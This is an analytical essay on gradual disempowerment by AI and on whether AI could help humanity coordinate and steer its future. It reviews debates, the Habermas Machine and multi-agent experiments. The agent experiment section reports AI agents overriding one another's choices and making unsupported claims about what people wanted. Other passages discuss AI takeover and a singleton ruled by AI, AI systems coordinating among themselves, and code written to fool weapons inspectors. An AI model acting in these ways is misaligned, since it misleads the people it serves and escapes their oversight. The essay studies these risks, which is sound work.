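States that live on oil partly show what people could lose to AI. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that such states lose their reason to look after their citizens because their money comes from oil instead of citizens' work. It wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are fairly prosperous, but they can't vote out their king. Their case suggests that a government may treat people well even when it doesn't need their work, but that those people then depend on its goodwill.

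Other countries with valuable resources have stayed free. *Is progress inevitable* lists Norway, Canada and Botswana, among others, and suggests that it is very hard to exclude a group again once institutions have included it. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, so its institutions may have kept it free. But most working-age Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, and no country has yet had a population whose work was worth nothing.

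### Being needed is different from being in control

Someone could accept all of this and still object that an input to a system doesn't control it. American farms once depended on horses, but the horses didn't decide how the farms were run. The objection is fair when applied to implicit alignment. When a government builds a clinic because it wants healthy steelworkers, the steelworkers have influenced what it does without deciding anything.

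But people can refuse on purpose. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers with orders to put down protests mutinied and joined the crowds, and within days the tsar abdicated. This power to refuse is a form of latent control. Every ruler who depends on human soldiers, police and clerks has to worry about it, but a ruler whose police were machines would have less reason to.

So AI could take away some real control, even by a fairly strict standard. But soldiers, workers and voters hold that control within particular countries, and their power to block their own rulers is not control by humanity over its trajectory.

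### Would the owners of AI still be in charge?

Tom Davidson, who studies risks from AI, doubts that all humans would lose out. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own the companies, land and machines and receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. The owners would also decide what to buy, so they would keep much of their influence over culture.

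Davidson expects this to concentrate power in a few hands, which he considers a serious danger. But if people have solved the technical problem of getting AI to do what they want, he sees little reason why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost everything, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that such a loss is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

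Kulveit replied that ownership on paper may not mean much, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the money. Duvenaud gave Wiblin the similar example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

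The example of the king is weaker than it looks. Another commenter on Davidson's post noted that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament, and that later kings gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. That resembles a violent takeover more than a gradual drift. The aristocrats fit the argument better, although they stayed rich and influential for a long time.

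A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that leaders might knowingly give up long-term control. A leader might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over. Once some leaders accepted such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up.

Duvenaud admits that he has no decisive argument against people keeping a small share of the income forever. He expects a comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxury apartments. He expects trouble later if the machine economy grows until land or energy becomes scarce, because using an acre to support one human family might then seem indefensibly wasteful.

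Davidson's objection seems stronger than the replies, at least for the next few decades, but it gives little reassurance to people who own almost nothing. If a few owners stay in charge, the victims are most people rather than all of humanity, and they lose power to other people. The objection that humanity never had collective control doesn't apply to that kind of loss.

### Would people let it happen?

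*Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026 by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, is the fullest critique of gradual scenarios. It examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper alongside one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulating until society collapses. Jedlička mainly objects that both papers treat technology as the driving force and people as onlookers, and that they extend current trends while assuming people's attitudes will stay the same.

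Both papers describe only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička argues that there would also be feedback in the other direction, as people noticed what was happening and resisted. How they react depends on what they believe. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, when a company dismisses workers, the political effect depends less on whether AI was the cause than on whether the public blames AI.

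Beliefs can then lead to organized action. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and his followers used that prediction to build movements that helped bring conflict about. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

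Countries would also take different paths. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls its companies. Early choices can last, as did the railway track width that Britain's Parliament chose in 1846. Jedlička therefore doubts that one process would disempower people everywhere.

Individuals would differ too. Some might grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others might resent systems that watch them or tell them what to do, since people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it.

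Jedlička concludes that society could change abruptly before the technology does. "Technological singularity" usually means a point at which AI progress becomes explosive. In what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", people react to the mere expectation of that point strongly enough to redirect AI development. If people predict disempowerment, their reaction could then prevent it.

Jedlička concedes that some of these paths might still end in disempowerment. A failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, and a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Jedlička also warns that although societies have corrected themselves in the past, that doesn't guarantee they could do so against machines cleverer than people. The paper doesn't specify when any of its mechanisms would prevail, so it widens the range of possible futures without showing which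 are likely.

The critique is right that people would resist, though it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who were warning about what could happen and hoped that people would prevent it. But much of the resistance it describes works because people are needed, and AI would remove that need. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI use in 2023 by going on strike, which worked because the studios needed scripts. Workers could lose even when employers needed them, as the Luddites did after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made breaking machines punishable by death. People are therefore most likely to succeed if they resist while others still need them.

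People might also fail to notice a harmful change in time. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge culture, so they may experience such a change as wanting something different. The argument is plausible for changes that take generations, but it is too strong as a general rule, since many parents who use smartphones all day still worry about what smartphones do to their children.

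The differences between countries may not last either. A country that kept people in charge of its economy and army could fall behind its rivals, as Japan did under the shoguns. If competition is weak or countries agree on limits, Jedlička's many paths are more likely to stay open.

Even if the critique is entirely right, it doesn't show that humanity steers. In a struggle between loyalists and radicals, each side would push for the future it wanted, and the result might be something neither chose.

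### Is "disempowerment" the right word?

The word "disempowerment" covers different kinds of loss. Sharma and colleagues use it for AI conversations that distort a person's beliefs or choices, and describe Kulveit and colleagues' version as more permanent and structural. They suggest the first could lead to the second: if people working with AI produce work that doesn't reflect their own values, but produce it faster than people working alone, competition will favour the distorted work.

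The word "disempowerment" fits some of the losses that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes well. A voter whose government can ignore elections has lost power, and so has a worker whose strike no longer costs anyone money. The word fits the loss of implicit alignment badly, because being useful to a government isn't a power over it. When tractors replaced horses, the horses lost the protection that came from being needed, rather than power, and people could lose that protection too.

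"Disempowerment" is therefore an acceptable term for losing influence, but it is misleading if it means losing control. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises the danger as one in which humans "lose control of their own civilization", and a critic could object that they never had it. Bales's term "disenfranchisement" avoids that objection.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument changes the subject from control to influence and protection, so it doesn't strictly refute the no-control objection. Even if both its premises are true, humanity can't lose control it never had. But the change is legitimate, because people who fear AI care about what will happen to them, and the objection gives them no reason to expect a good outcome.

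The objection makes the danger look worse. If humanity had been steering, it could respond to the loss of implicit alignment by steering more carefully, but if nobody has ever steered, people would lose one of the main things that kept their institutions serving them and have no established way to replace it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely accepts the argument, writes in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution. He thinks the prospects are worst for anyone who rejects, on principle, every collective way for humans to steer the future.

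## Could AI let humanity steer for the first time?

AI could weaken people's control over their institutions, but it could also improve foresight and coordination, which humanity has mostly lacked. So even if humanity has never controlled its trajectory, it might be able to in the future. The historical version of the no-control objection allows for this.

### From blind forces to deliberate steering

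Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas call such a change the Choice Transition. They describe history as a series of forces, each of which gave rise to the next. Ten billion years ago, events were best explained by galaxies and exploding stars. Ten million years ago they were best explained by evolution, and by ten thousand years ago partly by culture. The older forces continued to operate after new ones arose. Dinosaurs obeyed the laws of physics, for example, but evolution explains better than physics why some of them had feathers.

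Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call these forces blind because none of them was guided by foresight. Even early cultural change was blind in this sense, although the people involved could plan. They made cheese long before they knew about bacteria, and copied successful farming methods without knowing why they worked.

People today plan well on a small or medium scale, such as when they put up a building or run a vaccination campaign. They seldom try to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years, and they often fail when they do. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas attribute this to limited understanding, a preference for quick results, and poor coordination. They see these limits as a matter of degree, since people already have some ability to understand, be patient, and coordinate. The framers of the US Constitution and the founders of the United Nations partly succeeded at long-term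 planning, though both projects had important effects that nobody expected.

The Choice Transition would happen when some agent or coalition could decide which new forces shape the world. It would have to foresee those forces, care about the long run, and coordinate well enough to act. For example, such a coalition would have predicted how social media would affect politics and decided whether to accept those effects before billions of people had accounts. It would not need to be all-powerful, and it could consist of factions with different aims if they could reliably avoid outcomes that none of them wanted.

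Whoever steered this well could also prevent any rival force from taking over, so Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the change would probably be permanent. Their best guess is that it will happen eventually, though not necessarily with humans in charge. But they concede that the world might grow more complicated as fast as foresight improves, and AI would contribute to both.

### Three ways to keep competition from deciding

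Assadi asks what could prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He identifies three conditions, any of which might be enough: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban practices that would otherwise spread because they give an advantage. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but human societies have grown from small bands to empires and superpowers, which might suggest that a world state comes next. Governments might gradually give up power to a world state, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of the world's output from about 1% to about 15%. If AI gave a similar boost to a country that started at 15%, that country might end up with nearly all of the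 world's output.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a democratic world government, a dictator, or an AI system that ruled everyone. A singleton might still fail to steer, because it might not care what happens in a thousand years. A coalition that kept quarrelling over smaller matters could steer without being a singleton.

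Strong coordination would work like the ozone treaty, but it would have to cover every practice that threatened to take over. A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary, because a community that nobody could conquer could ignore its rivals. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands had something like this advantage until farming peoples had ships that could reach them. Some writers speculate that the distances between galaxies could one day protect communities in the same way. Such an advantage could prevent an evolutionary future, but it would not give humanity control of its trajectory, because each community would choose only its own future.

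Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Multiplying the invented figures 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 gives at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future. The chance could be higher because even if a world government forms, it might allow competition to continue, or collapse after a million years.

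The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. If luck gave humanity an even chance of escaping that future, the figure would halve from 0.21 to about 0.11. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first. If that chance were 10%, 0.21 would fall to 0.19.

The formula shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger, though it doesn't help anyone choose the figures. Someone who accepted 0.7 and 0.6 would have to be nearly 98% sure that defence will win to get the result below 1%.

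### Better forecasts

AI could help with foresight before it helps with anything as ambitious as a world government. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Cotton-Barratt and co-authors, proposes tools that track how reliable a source has been and flag manipulative rhetoric, along with personal assistants called "angels-on-the-shoulder".

Forecasting the next year is much easier than forecasting the next century. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' political predictions over two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. An AI system can practise on questions that events will soon settle, but no one can score its forecasts for 2126 in time to improve them. Better forecasts are therefore more likely to help people block specific dangers than to help them choose a long-run course. Molina and Rowland, for example, were able to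 warn that CFCs might destroy ozone without predicting the rest of the twenty-first century.

Forecasts could also reduce disagreement. Assadi suggests that some political disputes are really about facts, such as which policy would reduce poverty, and that better evidence might settle them. But accurate forecasts can make agreements harder to reach. If a northern country learned that warming would improve its harvests, it would have less reason to join a climate treaty than if it didn't know whether it would gain or lose.

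### Agreements that rivals can check

Rivals often fail to agree because neither can prove its claims without giving away secrets. Assadi thinks zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, might help. Suppose Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that one ball is red and another green. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If she were guessing, her chance of getting ten answers in a row right would be 1 in 1,024. Ten right answers are convincing, but the friend still doesn't know which ball is red.

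Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that AI inspectors could do something similar on a larger scale. An inspector could examine a whole laboratory, report only whether it had broken the agreement, and then be deleted. AI negotiators could share secrets with each other, agree on terms, and reveal only those terms.

Both sides would have to trust the software, and a 2015 programming competition showed how hard that can be. The Underhanded C Contest, working with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, invited programmers to write code that would help inspectors confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead. The code had to look correct to expert readers but secretly give false results. The winning entry altered how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass. A country using it could have got credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real warheads.

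AI might detect deceptive tricks more easily than people do, but it might also invent better ones. Assadi sees no good reason to be confident that future technology will favour honesty over deception.

### Promises that rivals can keep

Countries need a way to enforce an agreement as well as check that everyone is following it. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit money in advance and lose it if they cheat. In the example of the ten countries with smoky factories, a country gains $700 million by cheating, so losing a $1 billion deposit would leave it $300 million worse off.

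Someone has to hold the deposits, and countries have to be willing to pay them. Assadi mentions that cryptographic escrow services already exist, though criminals have been their main users. Even a secure deposit would not deter a country that expected cheating to make it the most powerful in the world.

More speculatively, Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement by themselves. Some writers go further and expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi is sceptical, because systems like today's might understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. Even perfect coordination among AI systems would not by itself put humans in control.

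### The will of humanity

Negotiation among governments leaves most people out. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose using AI to find out what everyone wants and to make powerful institutions act on it. Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the final, considered preferences that determine what that person does. They define the will of humanity as the set of every human's will, which they would store as a huge table where each row holds one person's preferences about possible futures.

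They wanted to make this information free to everyone, build it into the decisions of governments and companies, and ensure that the most powerful AI systems follow it. They say that turning the table into a decision requires a rule for combining people's preferences, and that they take no position on which rule is right.

That omits much of the problem. If people's preferences form a cycle, as in List and Koenig-Archibugi's example of emissions cuts, even a perfect table can't show which policy humanity wants. The table could still reveal agreement that people didn't know they had.

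### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to use AI to find agreement is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *Science* in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, explains how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The members then rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

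The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more than proportional weight.

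A 56% preference is a modest win over human mediators. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed more, because the system takes seconds where a person takes minutes. They hope this could ease a trade-off that the political scientist James Fishkin identified between including everyone equally, as a mass vote does, and discussing a question in depth, as a small citizens' assembly does.

But a faster mediator doesn't give participants more time. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Reading one sentence from every person on Earth, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,500 years. A global deliberation would therefore depend on AI summaries that hardly anyone could check against the originals. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine already infers people's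 preferences instead of asking for them directly, although participants vote at the end.

The goal of consensus is also open to objection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. A system that searches for statements everyone can accept may produce one too vague to settle anything.

### Newer experiments

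Later studies have tried AI in other roles, with encouraging but limited results.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could find the right answer only by sharing it. Some groups had an AI facilitator, which wasn't given the right answer but summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. Of the groups with the facilitator, 52 of 92 (57%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without it.

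That is a large improvement, but everyone in the experiment wanted the same thing, since members earned a bonus if they all chose the best candidate. Governments in a climate negotiation have conflicting interests as well as scattered information.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied real disagreements by recruiting 1,173 Americans to discuss policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. About 62% of the chatbot groups had a better discussion than the typical video group, while writing alone made no detectable difference. An AI model scored the discussions, though human checks supported its scores.

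People's opinions moved about as far with the chatbot as with the video, by an average of 0.73 and 0.79 points respectively on a seven-point scale. This is reassuring for anyone who fears such a system would manipulate people, but it also suggests that better discussions don't necessarily resolve more disagreements.

The hardest real test took place during a war, when Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024 (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). The groups held separate discussions, then a joint one. The system ranked statements by their lowest support in any group, so a statement with 70% and 65% support would beat one with 95% and 40%. AI then used the highest-ranked statements to write polished versions. Each final statement, including demands to world leaders, won at least 84% support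 on every side. However, peacebuilders are unusually willing to agree, and the study had no comparison group to show how much the AI contributed.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports on a larger exercise, its Global Dialogues, which brought more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries into six rounds of discussion about AI in 2025. That is impressive for a non-governmental project, but it is about one in every 800,000 people worldwide.

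One way around the shortage of time would be to let AI systems deliberate on people's behalf. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026), AI agents replayed the deliberations of 100 human groups on a logic puzzle, starting from the answers the groups' members had given. Under the fairest comparisons, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and the answers they agreed on weren't necessarily right. A government that relied on such a simulation could easily believe its people had reached a consensus when they hadn't.

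### When everyone has their own agent

Other proposals would give each person an AI agent to bargain for them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could always find a bargain that benefits everyone involved if bargaining took no money or effort. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind therefore hopes cheap AI negotiators could settle disputes that are now too much trouble to negotiate.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents for different people share scarce resources. It compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, using five leading models and 77 scenarios. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message one another. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The other figures are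 percentages of the best achievable result.

| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 |
| Merging software changes before a deadline | 92 | 81 |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic | 84 | 71 |

The group did worse with separate agents in all four kinds of task. In the budget task, larger teams often stalled. With one GPT model, 82% of agents took any action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. In the fourth task, which involved shared bookings and food orders, agents often overrode one another's choices or made unsupported claims about what people wanted.

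Separate agents can still cooperate successfully in some conditions. Clearer instructions raised the clinic team's score from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's. In the budget task, teams serving four or eight people also beat the single agent when they had a leader that ranked jobs by value. But the researchers supplied the instructions and appointed the leader. Rival states have no higher authority to do this for them, and they would have to agree on the rules before their agents could follow them.

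AI could also make competition fiercer. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that a company today can survive while honouring its owners' values, partly because a more ruthless rival can't expand overnight and employs people with consciences. A firm run by AI might copy itself quickly and have no such employees. Better negotiators would then have less room for compromise, and AI companies are already racing to build the systems that could cause this.

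### Would humanity be the one steering?

Even if AI made steering possible, a few people might do all of it. C. S. Lewis warned of this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is power that some people exercise over others by using nature. Aircraft, for example, carry people who can afford a ticket, but they also let governments bomb people.

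Lewis extended the argument to later generations. Each generation shapes the next through what it teaches and leaves behind, and each partly rebels against the one before. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it liked, those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, however advanced their machines, because their ancestors would have decided how to use them. A small group of "Conditioners" within that generation would make the decisions. They would have rejected traditional morality and treated it as something to redesign, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them. Lewis concluded that nature would have conquered humanity after all.

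The last step is questionable, since people can revise some of their values while relying on others. The earlier steps are harder to dispute, and AI makes them more relevant. Assadi imagines a civilization whose AI systems make the most important decisions and enforce the law. Unlike human rulers, they might never die or change their goals. He would count this as humanity choosing its future if "some group of humans" had chosen those goals.

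That is too generous for the question of whether humanity controls its trajectory. If ten people fixed the goals of an all-powerful AI, control would belong to those ten people alone. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global tyranny might be unusually stable, because people would have no freer country to compare it with or copy.

In reply to Lewis's worry, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say that the Choice Transition requires neither a ruling minority nor perfect control over descendants. A broad coalition could decide to leave later generations as many options as possible. Those generations would have no say in that decision, but they also have no say in any constitution they inherit, and they are much better off with one they can amend.

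Whether AI lets humanity steer depends partly on who gets to use it. A dictator with excellent forecasts and obedient machines would meet every requirement for the Choice Transition, but most people would have less control than they do now, when their rulers still depend on them.

### Must coordination come first?

Sharing control widely would itself take coordination. States would have to agree on who sets the goals of the most capable AI systems and how to stop anyone from seizing those systems. If humanity needs advanced AI before it can coordinate, and needs to coordinate before it can safely build advanced AI, then it has no safe way to achieve either.

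Governments are at least discussing how to govern AI. In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). Recurring themes included closing divides between countries and protecting children. But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from later that month, describes a growing split between the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

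The circularity is only partial, because some useful tools need neither a treaty nor superhuman AI. A ministry can use a better forecasting system without asking its rivals, and a citizens' assembly can use an AI facilitator now. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* criticises Krier for seeming to imply that people must wait for human-level AI before improving how they coordinate, when many of the components already exist. Such tools might make a small agreement possible, and checking compliance with it might make a larger one easier to trust.

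But competition will probably favour some of these tools over others. A government has its own reasons to buy a system that predicts what its rivals will do, but much less reason to install an inspector that would catch it cheating, unless its rivals install one too. Without a deliberate effort to build them, the tools most useful for steering together may therefore be the last to arrive. In a 2025 paper listed on Forethought's *Our research* page, Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call for speeding up such tools, which they say could help people work together "if they're available in time".

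Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a broad coalition able to steer probably isn't feasible today, but might become feasible before any one group could seize control. Assadi gives a reason for caution about all such plans, which is that the more someone believes competition rather than decisions shapes history, the less they should expect that deciding to stop competition would work.
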